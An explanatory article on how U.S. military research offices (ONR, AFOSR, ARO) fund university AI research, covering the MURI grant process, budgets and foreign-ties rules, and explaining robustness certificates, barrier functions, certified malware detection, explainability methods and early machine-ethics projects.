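# U.S. military research offices' funding of AI robustness and verification research

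## How the three offices fund university AI research

The U.S. military services fund basic research at universities through the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) and the Army Research Office (ARO). All three belong to the U.S. Department of Defense, which has gone by the name Department of War since September 2025. Their grants support research in oceanography, chemistry, materials science, mathematics and artificial intelligence. The AI grants fund work on machine learning that withstands attack, that engineers can prove safe, or whose decisions a person can understand.

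Congress created ONR in 1946, four years before it created the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of academic science. In 1951, the Air Force set up AFOSR, and the Army opened at Duke University an Office of Ordnance Research, which later became ARO.

The three offices make smaller grants than the better-known Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), often for longer, and expect papers and trained students more than prototypes. A DARPA programme manager usually starts from a capability that the military lacks and pays several competing teams, many of them led by companies, to build towards it. A programme typically lasts three or four years and can cost tens of millions of dollars. A team that misses a milestone may lose its funding.

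The offices' largest programme for funding AI research is the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a joint programme of five-year team grants that began in 1985. It pays only for basic research. The fiscal 2026 call for proposals, the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, takes its definition of basic research from the Department's financial rules, which describe it as systematic study to understand phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". A general method for proving properties of neural networks would qualify, but a hardened target recogniser for one model of drone would count as applied research, which has its own budget category. The definition also requires the work to be in fields related to long-term national security needs.

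### Robustness, verification and explainability

A drone might carry an image classifier, a program trained on labelled photographs to attach a label such as "truck" or "ambulance" to what the camera sees.

The classifier is robust if it keeps giving correct labels when something disturbs the picture. The disturbance may be an accident, such as haze, or an attack. For example, an attacker might paint an ambulance's roof with a pattern that a person would ignore but that makes the classifier label it a truck. An input altered on purpose to cause an error is called an adversarial input.

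Engineers can look for such errors by testing, but a test covers only the pictures they try. Even if each pixel in a 100-by-100 grey picture can only become one step brighter, become one step darker or stay the same, there are 3^10,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 4,700 digits. In verification, engineers instead try to prove that f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ whose pixels all lie within ε of those in x, where x is the original picture, f(x) is its label and ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel.

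The guarantee covers only the stated set of pictures. Paint on a roof changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it can fall outside a set of small changes and still fool a verified classifier. The proof also doesn't show that the original label was right. If the classifier mistakes the unaltered ambulance for a truck, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on every nearly identical picture.

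The drone's classifier is explainable if the operator can learn why it gave a particular label. The operator might learn that the label depended on the red cross on the vehicle's roof. If it depended on the hospital car park around the vehicle instead, the operator would have good reason to distrust the classifier elsewhere. Explainability does not guarantee robustness, since a simple rule can be easy to explain and still easy to fool. A network can also remain opaque to its users even when it has been formally verified.

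### From topic to grant

Officials at the three offices write the topics for MURI grants, and this is where a military interest enters the process. The fiscal 2026 call had 22 topics, five from AFOSR, eight from ARO and nine from ONR, on subjects as different as signalling in fungal networks and the monitoring of generative AI. A professor whose idea fits none of the topics has to look for another kind of grant, although the offices treat the descriptions as a guide and welcome approaches they did not foresee.

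Only U.S. universities with degree programmes in science or engineering may apply for MURI money. Companies, military laboratories, federally funded research centres and foreign institutions may join the work but may not receive that money, even through a university. They can submit a separate request for other funds. The topic chief, the official who is responsible for the topic and takes applicants' technical questions, evaluates that request alongside the main proposal.

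Teams could first send a white paper of up to four pages, due on 2 May 2025. This step was optional, but the offices strongly recommended it to spare teams the work of writing proposals with little chance of success. The topic chief judged the white papers, alone or with a panel, and informally encouraged or discouraged a full proposal. The chief could also suggest that a team find different partners. The offices planned to send these replies by 13 June. Full proposals, with a technical part of up to 25 pages, were due on 5 September 2025.

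The Office of Naval Research call has seven review criteria. Scientific merit and the potential to advance fundamental understanding come first, followed by potential relevance to the Department's mission. Reviewers also consider the investigators, their facilities, the realism of the costs, and the effect of contacts with military laboratories and industry. A proposal therefore needs a military rationale as well as good science, even though it may not promise a product.

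Government scientists do the technical evaluation. They may consult outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements, but only government staff choose the winners. At the National Science Foundation, by contrast, officials usually base their decisions on reviews by panels of outside academics. A MURI topic chief has unusual influence because the same official may have helped write the topic, advised the applicants, screened their white papers and chaired the panel. Senior officials then recommend which proposals to fund, and a panel may propose funding only part of a proposal.

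The offices expected to notify winners in January 2026 and to start the grants on 1 May. The Department announced the awards on 29 October 2026, almost eighteen months after the white papers were due. Winners may well have heard sooner, since grants can start before they are publicly announced. Even on the original schedule, researchers would be working until 2031 on a topic that an official had written by the spring of 2025, in a field where new models appear every few months.

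The topic chief's role continues after the award. Sponsor and researchers typically meet in person twice a year for a day-long project review, and hold further meetings by video. A larger programme review of two or three days usually takes place once a year. The offices credit the programme's success to this close management and to their officials' research guidance. Yet the usual instrument is a grant, which U.S. law reserves for work in which the government does not expect to be substantially involved. ARO can instead use a cooperative agreement, which allows such involvement. Under a grant, officials have to guide the work mostly through advice, though the researchers know that later payments depend on satisfactory progress.

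### The odds and the money

Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) gives the Department's figures for the round. Reviewers narrowed 451 four-page white papers to 74 full proposals (16.4%), of which 20 (27.0%) won funding. The overall success rate was 4.4%.

Each topic drew an average of about 20 white papers and three full proposals. The 22 topics resulted in 20 awards, so at least two topics received no grant, which the call explicitly allowed.

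The awards total $150 million, or $7.5 million per team over five years. That is $1.5 million per team each year, the usual ceiling in the call. The offices had expected to award about $170 million, subject to later appropriations, and the additional $20 million would have paid for two or three more teams. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* lists 26 teams sharing $185 million. The 2026 round has nearly a quarter fewer teams, and inflation has since reduced what each dollar buys.

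A MURI grant is less generous per professor than its total suggests. Topics usually limit a team to six funded faculty members. If six people share $1.5 million a year equally, each gets $250,000 a year, or $1.25 million over the life of the grant. After university overhead, each share supports perhaps two or three doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Each member of a four-person team would get $375,000 a year, so applicants have to weigh breadth of expertise against the size of each share. The 2026 teams come from 57 institutions, an average of nearly three per team, or more if some institutions belong to several teams.

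The offices also make grants to individual researchers. A professor normally applies under a standing announcement, often after discussing the idea with a programme officer, and has more say over the research question than under a MURI topic. Young-investigator grants are for researchers early in their careers. According to the Office of Naval Research's *2026 Young Investigators*, ONR has run its programme since 1985 for academics on the tenure track or in equivalent posts, and a typical grant is $750,000 over three years. Grants pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and equipment.

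Over three years, that also comes to $250,000 a year. A professor in a full-sized MURI team gets about the same annual sum as an assistant professor with their own ONR grant, but the MURI lasts two years longer and funds up to five colleagues working on the same problem. A team matters for robustness and verification research, where one project may need a logician, a control engineer and a machine learning specialist.

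### Freedom to publish, and security review

Researchers with these grants may ordinarily publish what they find. President Reagan established this rule in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, and the Department of Defense restated it in a May 2010 memorandum. Under that memorandum, the Department places no restrictions on the conduct or reporting of unclassified "contracted fundamental research". The term covers all work paid for from the Department's basic research budget, wherever it takes place, and applied research it funds on university campuses.

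Statutes, regulations and executive orders still apply, including export controls on military technology. The Department may also agree restrictions in advance for applied research that would probably reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defence, though it describes such cases as rare. Because MURI money comes from the basic research budget, these agreed restrictions should rarely affect MURI teams, which can present work such as a proof about neural networks at a conference without prior military review.

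The Department has more control over whom its grantees work with. After a panel has chosen a proposal on its merits, officials examine the principal investigator and other key researchers for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They began doing this under a common policy in June 2023. In January 2026 the Department tightened the system by ordering a shared repository of risk reviews, more spot checks of existing awards and, where practicable, automated vetting (Department of War, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*).

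On 9 March the Department of War (2026) issued new criteria that list 13 sets of prohibited entities, including Chinese military companies and foreign universities that it accuses of improper technology transfer. The department will not fund a project that includes joint fundamental research with a listed entity or uses equipment from one. It also will not fund a key researcher who takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", broadly a foreign scheme that pays or rewards people for conduct such as passing on intellectual property without permission. A senior official can grant a waiver for work with listed academic institutions if the waiver is in the interest of national security.

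The rule for past joint papers is milder. If a key researcher has published with someone at a listed institution within the last five years, the university must agree on measures to reduce the risk, but officials should not reject the proposal for that reason alone. The milder rule matters in machine learning because American and Chinese academics often write papers together. The House version of the defence authorization act included a stricter measure, the SAFE Research Act, but the University of Washington reports that the final act left it out.

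In August 2026 the Department ordered 30 universities to audit their links with foreign institutions on a list of 130, most of them Chinese, and report by the end of the month. The universities had to assess what sensitive research these partners might have seen and end problematic ties where necessary, or risk losing their eligibility for federal money, according to Bennet (2026), in *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities*. An official who spoke anonymously told the Associated Press that Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins were among the 30, according to Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the Department had implied wrongdoing without evidence. She also feared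 that universities would have to answer for partnerships older than the list.

On 19 October the Department declared the problem solved, citing more than 80 "termination-related" actions. That count probably overstates the order's effect. *DOD Declares Foreign Partnerships Audit a Success* (Custer, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* analysis of replies from 17 universities. Many had already planned to end the programmes or said the partnerships involved no sensitive technology. Six intended to keep at least some of their Chinese ties.

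### The budget for basic research

Congress cut at least part of the Department's basic research in fiscal 2026, though by less than the White House had asked. The clearest figures are for the Army. Southern Illinois University's *FY27 Appropriations*, a table of federal research budgets, lists the Army's main basic research line at $334.7 million in fiscal 2024, $297.7 million in fiscal 2025 and $258.2 million in fiscal 2026, a drop of 13% in the last year and 23% over two years. The administration had requested $237.7 million for fiscal 2026, a 20% cut from the year before. The line supports individual grants from ARO and work in the Army's own laboratories. MURI's team grants are funded from a separate line for university research initiatives, so these figures do not show how their funding changed.

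Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, puts the Department's overall cut to basic research at 5%, but a vendor's figure deserves less trust than the budget table. The authorization act bars the Department from changing the overhead rates it pays universities without first consulting them and planning a transition.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a final budget. The White House had asked for a record $1.5 trillion for defence, 44% more than the year before, but MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the Department's research and development funding would decline under the plan. That category includes weapons development, which costs far more than university science. The outline the White House published in April lacked full programme-level detail, as CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* noted. In early December the government was running on a stopgap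 law due to expire on 11 December, and congressional negotiators had not yet agreed on the year's research budgets.

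## Robust and verifiable machine learning: what the grants studied

Attackers had already broken many defences against adversarial inputs when ARO and ONR began to fund large teams in this field in 2020 and 2021. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) recounts that six of the nine defences due to appear at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 were broken months before it took place, and thirteen more soon afterwards. Because a defence that stops every known attack can still fail against a new one, many researchers turned to certificates, proofs that cover all attacks of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet.

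### Certificates for classifiers

A robustness certificate for a classifier f at a single input x proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

Suppose a simple classifier takes two numbers, a and b, and computes the margin 2a − b + 0.3. It answers "truck" if the margin is positive and "ambulance" otherwise. At (a, b) = (0.5, 0.4), the margin is 0.9, so the answer is "truck". An attacker who can change each number by at most ε does the most damage by lowering a by ε and raising b by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε = 3ε. The margin is therefore at least 0.9 − 3ε, and the answer is provably safe for every ε below 0.3. No larger certificate is possible, because at ε = 0.3 the attacker can reach (0.2, 0.7), where the margin is zero and the answer changes to "ambulance".

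This is hard for deep networks because no single formula gives their margin. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive sum and replace a negative one with zero. For any given pattern of which units pass on their sums, the margin is a simple formula like the one above. But n units allow up to 2^n such patterns, which for 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shoukry (2024) notes in *CAREER* that exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow.

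Practical tools compute bounds instead of exact answers. They calculate a range guaranteed to contain each unit's output, then use those ranges to bound the next layer. The bounds are valid but loose. Suppose two units always output the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each unit's range will compute a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, the bounds can become too loose to prove anything, even about a robust network, so a missing certificate doesn't show that an attack exists.

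The certified distances can also be very small. For photographs, the best method that Huang and colleagues cite correctly classified 71% of a standard test set under any attack up to a certain size. That limit, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was half the range of one pixel value. Turning or blurring a picture so slightly that a person might not notice changes it by far more. Training a network on altered pictures has a similar weakness, since it mostly protects against the kinds of alteration in the training set. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* proposes retraining models repeatedly as researchers discover new kinds.

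### Barrier functions for controllers

A controller is a program that steers a machine. Each of the controller's decisions affects the situations the machine meets next, so a proof of safety has to cover the machine's whole path. *Robust Data-Driven Safe Control using Density Functions* (Zheng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as robustly safe if no path from a given set of starting states enters a given set of unsafe states under any disturbance within a given range.

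The usual way to prove this is to find a barrier function B, which assigns a number to every state. B must be zero or less at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and, under every permitted disturbance, falling whenever it equals zero. The machine cannot then reach an unsafe state, because B would have to rise through zero, which the last condition rules out.

For example, a robot is 10 m from a wall and must stay at least 2 m away. If d is its distance from the wall, B can be 2 − d, which is now −8, and the spare distance is d − 2, or 8 m. If the robot's speed towards the wall in metres per second may not exceed 0.5 times the spare distance in metres, the limit is 4 m/s at 10 m from the wall, 2 m/s at 6 m and zero at 2 m. This is a common relaxed form of the condition, which lets B rise towards zero but more and more slowly as it gets closer. Even if the robot always drives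 at the limit, its spare distance never reaches zero. After t seconds it is 8e^(−0.5t) metres, which is 2.9 m after two seconds and about 5 cm after ten.

The proof holds for any program that obeys the speed limit. A neural network could choose the speed while a few lines of ordinary code cap it at the limit, but the proof would then cover only the two together, not the network alone.

The proof also assumes that the robot changes speed instantly, checks its distance continuously and has an accurate distance sensor. If the robot checked only every three seconds, it would travel 12 m at its first permitted speed and hit the wall. A sensor that read 3 m too far would show 5 m when the robot reached the line, and the rule would let the robot continue at 1.5 m/s. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.5 m can subtract that amount from every reading, which lowers the first speed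 limit to 3.75 m/s. The proof cannot establish that maximum error, so engineers have to find it by testing the sensor.

### The Penn grant: learning modelled on children

In 2020 ARO awarded $6 million over five years, under the topic "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning", to a team led by Insup Lee at the University of Pennsylvania. The team included six computer scientists and engineers from the university and Julia Parish-Morris of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, who studies how children develop language (Lerner, 2020, *Penn Engineering and CHOP Researchers Receive $6 Million Grant to Make AI*).

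*Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks*, a proposal by Lee, Bastani and colleagues, used "adversarial" more broadly than most researchers do. The term covered deliberate tampering as well as dust on a camera lens, rotated objects and nightfall, which do not fit within a small perturbation bound ε. The team wanted to protect the training data as well as the finished system. They proposed copying how young children learn. Without needing millions of labelled pictures, children form concepts, test them, reuse them in new settings and decide whom to trust. A classifier that recognises things by their shape and by how their parts relate should be harder to fool with noise or a change of texture.

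The University of Pennsylvania's project has ended, and its *Project Overview & Accomplishments* gives results for dozens of methods, most of them scores on standard tests. One method, SuperStAR, learned to choose image transformations that undo corruption such as noise or blur before an image is classified, and the team puts the accuracy it recovered at 14.21%. Another built robot skills from reusable neural modules, which sped up learning by 82.5%. A detector for attacks on video was right more than 85% of the time. The summary doesn't give baselines for these figures, so they are hard to compare with other work. None of them is a proven guarantee, and an attacker who knew how the video detector worked might do much better against it than the attacks in the test did.

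The team also tested its methods on a robot that stood in for future military machines. The robot went on scavenger hunts with interference, which combined navigation, perception and control. In live demonstrations at a robotics conference in 2022, it kept learning during disruptions and predicted which parts of its surroundings were occupied even when objects blocked its view. Another demonstration that year, "Sticky Mittens", drew on psychology research in which babies too young to grasp objects wore Velcro mittens, so that they could pick up toys and learn from the experience. The robot was similarly given partly completed skills from an expert, which let it explore a long task more efficiently and safely.

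The part of the project closest to proof grew out of *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018), a tool that predates the grant. Verisig was designed to verify a neural network together with the machine it steers. It works on networks whose units apply the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve σ that satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). This property lets Verisig rewrite the network as a set of differential equations, the same kind of mathematics that describes the machine's motion. Existing software can then combine the two to compute a region that contains every state the machine could reach. If that region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe.

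The difficulty is again slack. Suppose the software encloses the reachable states in an upright square, and the motion turns that square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square around the result has sides about 1.4 times as long. After ten such turns, the sides are 32 times as long, although the true region has not grown. Verisig 2.0 reduces this growth by describing the region with Taylor models, which combine polynomials with small error terms. The Penn team reports that Verisig became more precise and could handle larger problems during the grant. Researchers still build on it, and *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) cites both versions.

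### The Northeastern grant: guarantees from control theory

In 2021, ONR granted $7.5 million to a team from Northeastern University, the University of Michigan, Johns Hopkins University and the University of California, Berkeley, for a project called Control and Learning Enabled Verifiable Robust AI. The team's eight members included biologists who study how electric fish move to sense their surroundings better. According to the University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer*, $900,000 went to Necmiye Ozay's Michigan group, which wanted to work out when a machine should rely on learning and when it should rely on control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems.

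Control theory can show in advance that some networks are unsuited to a task. For example, a car that parks itself with only a partial view of its surroundings has to keep track of how far through the manoeuvre it is. A feedforward network cannot do this, however much training data it has, because it computes each output from its current input alone.

Mario Sznaier, who led the project, wanted AI that could "guarantee that under no conditions will humans be harmed". A method by Zheng, Sznaier and colleagues shows what such a guarantee looks like in practice. Their paper acknowledges a 2021 ONR grant, very probably this one, and funding from AFOSR and the National Science Foundation.

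The researchers dropped the assumption that engineers know exactly how the machine moves. Instead, the engineers record its behaviour and work out every model consistent with the data. Suppose a robot's real speed is g times the speed its controller requests, and g is unknown. The controller requests 2 m/s, and the engineers measure 1.8 m/s with an error of at most 0.2 m/s. Then g is between 0.8 and 1.0, and the controller has to be safe for every value in that range. Further measurements can narrow the range.

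The team then searched for the controller and its proof at the same time. With an ordinary barrier function, the conditions multiply the unknown numbers in B by those in the controller u, and a solver can get stuck on a poor answer. Zheng and colleagues instead used a density function ρ, which works like a barrier function with the signs reversed. It is zero or more at the start, negative in unsafe states and rising whenever it equals zero. They treated the product ψ = ρu as a single unknown. This makes the conditions linear in ρ and ψ, which avoids the problem, and dividing ψ by ρ gives the controller.

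The guarantee holds if the machine's motion follows polynomials up to a known degree, and if the measurement errors and later disturbances stay within known limits. Engineers also need to measure the machine's full state and how fast it is changing. Zheng and colleagues illustrated the method with numerical examples, not on a physical machine.

In *AI can't land a plane on the Hudson River in an emergency* (Ramjug, 2021), Sznaier imagined a case that tests these assumptions, in which a drone has been shot and must work out whether it can still finish its mission and get home. If the damage halves its thrust, the drone may no longer match any model that fits the old records. The proof then no longer applies until the drone has gathered new data, and the drone has to fly without a guarantee in the meantime.

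The method also becomes harder to use as the number of variables grows. It shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. For a polynomial of degree four, the computer has to fill in a square table with one row for each constant, variable, squared variable and product of two variables. Six variables, enough for a drone's position and velocity, need 28 rows. If the 10,000 pixels of a small grey picture were the variables, the table would need about 50 million rows. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reports that barrier functions in general also scale poorly to controllers that steer by camera.

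### Two teams on cyber defence

ARO's 2021 topic on cyber defence, "Cyber Autonomy through Robust Learning and Effective Human/Bot Teaming", produced two separate grants. The Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)*, a list of that year's winners, includes one, to a team led by Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A supplementary Department of Defense list with the same title includes the other, to Farinaz Koushanfar of the University of California San Diego. The two are easy to confuse, perhaps because San Diego has a role in both. Kamalika Chaudhuri, also a professor there, belongs to Jha's team and was to receive $750,000, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Science Professor Will Help Defend Human-Bot Teams Against Adversaries* (2021).

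Neither list includes dollar amounts. ARO's grants that year were typically $1.25 million a year for three years, with an option for two more, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards grants to seven academic teams* (2021). At that rate, each team could receive up to $6.25 million over five years.

Koushanfar's project studies groups of software agents that defend a network without a reliable central controller. According to UC San Diego's *AutoComBOT*, the team models the agents and their links as a graph, which it uses to derive attacks, defences and bounds on what each can achieve. The team also works on agents that monitor themselves, adapt to an adversary and deceive it.

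Jha's team studies how human analysts and machine learning programs can defend a network together. Psychologists work with security researchers on the project, and the Australian government pays for the share of three Australian universities, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Building better human-bot cybersecurity teams*. The team argued that most robustness research dealt with images and sound, while security analysts work with malware and network logs.

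Huang and colleagues used money from both the ARO grant and its Australian counterpart to study malware detection. A malware detector reads a program's bytes and decides whether the program is harmful. An attacker can insert bytes as well as change them, and one extra byte at the start shifts everything after it, so comparing two files position by position makes little sense. The researchers instead measured the distance between two files as the number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

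The method randomly deletes most of the file, runs the detector on what is left, repeats this about a thousand times and takes a majority vote. Suppose it deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, and an attacker has altered 128 bytes. The chance that all 128 are deleted is 0.995^128, or about 53%. In those cases only bytes from the original file remain, so the alterations have no effect. The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most about 47 percentage points. If 99% of the votes on the original file were for "malware", at least 51% still will be, and the verdict does not change. Because the vote is a random sample, the certificate holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

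On the first of two collections of Windows programs, the method gave the correct verdict, with a certificate for 128 bytes, on 91% of the test files. The median certificate was 137 bytes, close to the maximum of 138 that a unanimous vote gives at this deletion rate. A higher rate allows larger certificates but leaves the detector fewer bytes to analyze. At 99.9%, the median certificate rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy on unaltered files fell to 83.7%, compared with 96.5% at the lower rate and 98.9% for the ordinary detector. The method did worse on the second collection, where deleting 99% of the bytes cut accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median certificate of only 68 bytes.

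A certificate for 137 bytes covers about 0.06% of a typical file in the first collection, and an attacker can edit more. But Huang and colleagues found that 83% of the matches from a widely used set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so attackers could evade most of those rules with a small edit. They also tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits. Their method lowered the attackers' success rate the most in four of the six, even though four of the attacks made changes well beyond the certified distance.

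In 2018 AFOSR and the Air Force Research Laboratory had already given $5 million for a related centre at Wisconsin, the Machines, Algorithms and Data Lab, led by Robert Nowak. It aimed to train models on less labelled data, draw on the brain's efficiency, keep algorithms predictable when data are corrupt, and protect them from attack (Million-Weaver and Nienow, 2018, *Air Force-backed center to make machine learning more independent, predictable, secure*). One of its members, the computer scientist Jerry Zhu, later joined Jha's team.

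### How large a system can researchers verify?

Formal proofs about neural networks still cover systems far smaller than today's language models. Shoukry reported in 2024 that his group could verify networks with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in a few seconds, but these networks had a special structure that made them easy to verify. The National Science Foundation funded the work, rather than any of the three offices. The largest language models with published sizes have about a trillion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many, and their designers did not build them to be easy to verify.

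Voting methods like the malware detector's avoid this problem because they rely only on a model's answers and not on its internal structure. They could in principle work on a language model, but they would need about a thousand runs for each answer and probably some retraining on damaged text.

But deciding what the proof should establish is harder. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word. A program that judges the writer's mood ought to give them different answers, so a certificate that its answer stays the same under every one-word change would guarantee that it gets at least one wrong. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* describes a similar problem with cameras. An engineer can easily write "stay 2 m from the wall" as a formula about distance, but nobody has a formula that identifies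 every picture showing a wall less than 2 m away.

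## Explanation, machine ethics and the evaluation of generative models

A certificate can show that a classifier's answer will not change, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gave that answer. The Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists 26 project titles for the fiscal 2020 round, which produced the Penn grant, and none of them mentions explanation.

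A project's title is only a crude guide to whether its research could help explain a model's decisions. The Penn team wanted classifiers to recognise things by their parts, which could also make their decisions easier to explain. In the same round, ONR funded "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning", led by Richard Baraniuk, and ARO funded a project on "certifiable automated reasoning", led by Arthur Jaffe. But a theory of why networks learn would not explain to a drone operator why a particular network labelled an ambulance a truck. DARPA ran the Department's large programme on explaining individual decisions.

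### Explaining a decision

DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. *Deep Learning and Security* (2019) gives the agency's definition, which says that a system should explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Users should therefore be able to predict the system's failures as well as see the reason for each output.

DARPA slides held by the National Security Archive illustrate explainable AI with a picture of a cat. An explainable system would give the label, list features such as fur, whiskers and claws, and point to the relevant part of the picture. In a military example, an analyst searches a large collection of video and pictures, and the system recommends a scene of two trucks being loaded. The analyst needs the explanation to decide whether to use the recommendation.

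One method from the programme, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE), appears in DARPA slides hosted by Indiana University. In one example, a network scores a satellite picture 63% for "solar farm" and 23% for "shopping mall". RISE covers random parts of the picture, runs the network on each altered copy and records the scores. The importance of a pixel for "solar farm" is the average solar-farm score over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible.

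If that average is 50% for pixels in the rows of panels and 30% for those in a nearby car park, the panels appear bright on the solar-farm map and the car park appears dark. The same copies also produce a map for "shopping mall", where the car park may well be the bright part.

RISE works on any classifier because it needs only the scores. However, it shows which parts of an image affect the score, not what the network detects there. A bright patch over solar panels is consistent with a network that detects solar panels or one that detects any dark, evenly spaced rectangles. The half-covered pictures may also be unlike anything in the training set, so the network's scores on them can be odd.

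Oregon State University received a four-year DARPA grant for a project, led by Alan Fern, to turn the decisions of deep networks into sentences and visualisations. Sentences are easier to read than heat maps, but a program that learns to write convincing reasons can produce ones that have little to do with the network's actual computation. DARPA's stated goal was for users to "appropriately trust" these systems, and by that standard a good explanation of a bad classifier should make users trust the classifier less.

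The services have also funded explainability work outside the MURI programme. Charles River Analytics won a $3 million Navy contract, supported by ONR, for software to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The company intends the software for Navy and Marine Corps mission planning. The Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator lists a project that combines explainable AI with "transparent value alignment".

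### Two early attempts at machine ethics

An explanation helps a person judge a machine's decision. Researchers in machine ethics try to make the decision acceptable in the first place.

With funding from ARO, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, which he described in a 2009 report with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. The governor is a separate program between the robot's planner and its weapon. When the planner proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against two lists. One contains prohibitions, drawn mainly from the laws of war, and the other contains obligations, such as an order to attack a certain kind of target. The robot may fire only if

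(no prohibition applies) and (at least one obligation applies).

A robot without orders does not fire, even if no rule forbids the shot. If a proposed shot passes these checks, the governor compares the available weapons and aiming points and estimates the harm to civilians from each. It blocks the shot if every option would cause harm out of proportion to the target's military value. In one of Arkin's simulated cases, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor did not allow it to fire.

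Like a speed cap on a neural network, the governor is only as reliable as the robot's sensors. It can apply its rules perfectly and still permit an unlawful attack if the sensors misidentify a funeral as a military meeting. Proportionality is also hard to assess, because someone has to assign numbers to civilian harm and military value before the program can compare them.

In 2014 ONR awarded a five-year, $7.5 million MURI grant for research on moral competence in robots. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University led the team, whose partners included Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The researchers wanted to learn what human moral competence consists of and then build some of it into a robot's software.

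In one of the team's examples, a robot medic carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital comes across a Marine with a broken leg and has to decide whether to stop. If it stops, it may find that it can save the Marine only by pulling the leg straight, which will cause great pain. Arkin's lists would be little use here, because the robot has two conflicting obligations and ought to break a general rule against causing pain. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer proposed that the robot run a very fast ethical check on every action and switch to slower logical reasoning about its duties when the check flagged a problem.

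Scheutz's laboratory also worked on robots that can refuse orders. Before obeying, the robot checks whether it knows how to do the task and is able to do it, whether the speaker has the authority to ask, and whether the action would break a norm. In a demonstration, a small robot refused to walk off the edge of a table until the person giving the order promised to catch it. This works well for a table edge, which the programmers had foreseen, but it is much harder to give a robot all the norms it might need in a war.

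### AFOSR's topic on ethical constructs

AFOSR returned to machine ethics in the fiscal 2026 Office of Naval Research call, with a topic called "Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems". AFOSR wants mathematics that lets a learning system take in ethical rules, interpret them and exchange them with people and other machines. The rules may differ between contexts, and the system should refine them over its working life. It also has to decide quickly, on a computer small enough for an autonomous vehicle. AFOSR asks teams to propose ways to measure ethical behaviour but accepts that they may not finish validating their methods within the grant period.

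The topic cites Arkin's report, a textbook on humanitarian law and a paper on barrier functions, but AFOSR doubts that existing tools will be enough. It expects ordinary control methods to work only in trivial scenarios. A barrier function needs a boundary that engineers can write down, but ethics, which the officials describe as a social construct, has no agreed boundary of this kind. Statistical methods would need large-scale experiments and large amounts of data, which AFOSR considers not entirely realistic for defence.

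The officials also question whether risk is the right thing to measure. Suppose a drone can take one route that will certainly injure one bystander, or another with a 1% chance of injuring 100. The expected number of injuries is one in both cases, so a system that minimises expected injuries would rank the routes equally. Many people would see a difference, especially if the one bystander is identifiable or has agreed to the risk.

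AFOSR officials also argue that people developed ethical theories for human society, so researchers should not assume that ethical concepts in learning systems will mirror them. They add that people perceive ethical behaviour differently in humans and in robots. Scheutz, Bertram Malle of Brown and colleagues found support for this second claim in two online studies with 316 participants in total. Participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed the robot more than the human if it did not.

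That evidence supports a narrower conclusion than AFOSR's. It shows that people hold robots to different standards, but those are still human standards. A researcher could accept the finding and conclude that robots need different human rules, without any new theory of machine ethics. The laws of war also bind the commander who sends the robot, whatever concepts its software uses.

AFOSR excludes work on bias, fairness and transparency from the topic, and its only stated reason is that these are "known questions", though they may not be solved. The Department's ethical principles for AI, which the topic cites, include commitments to reduce unintended bias and to use transparent methods. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because AFOSR asks elsewhere in the topic for theories and experiments "towards explainability". A team could probably study how a robot explains an ethical choice, but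 a proposal to measure whether a target classifier makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another would be a poor fit.

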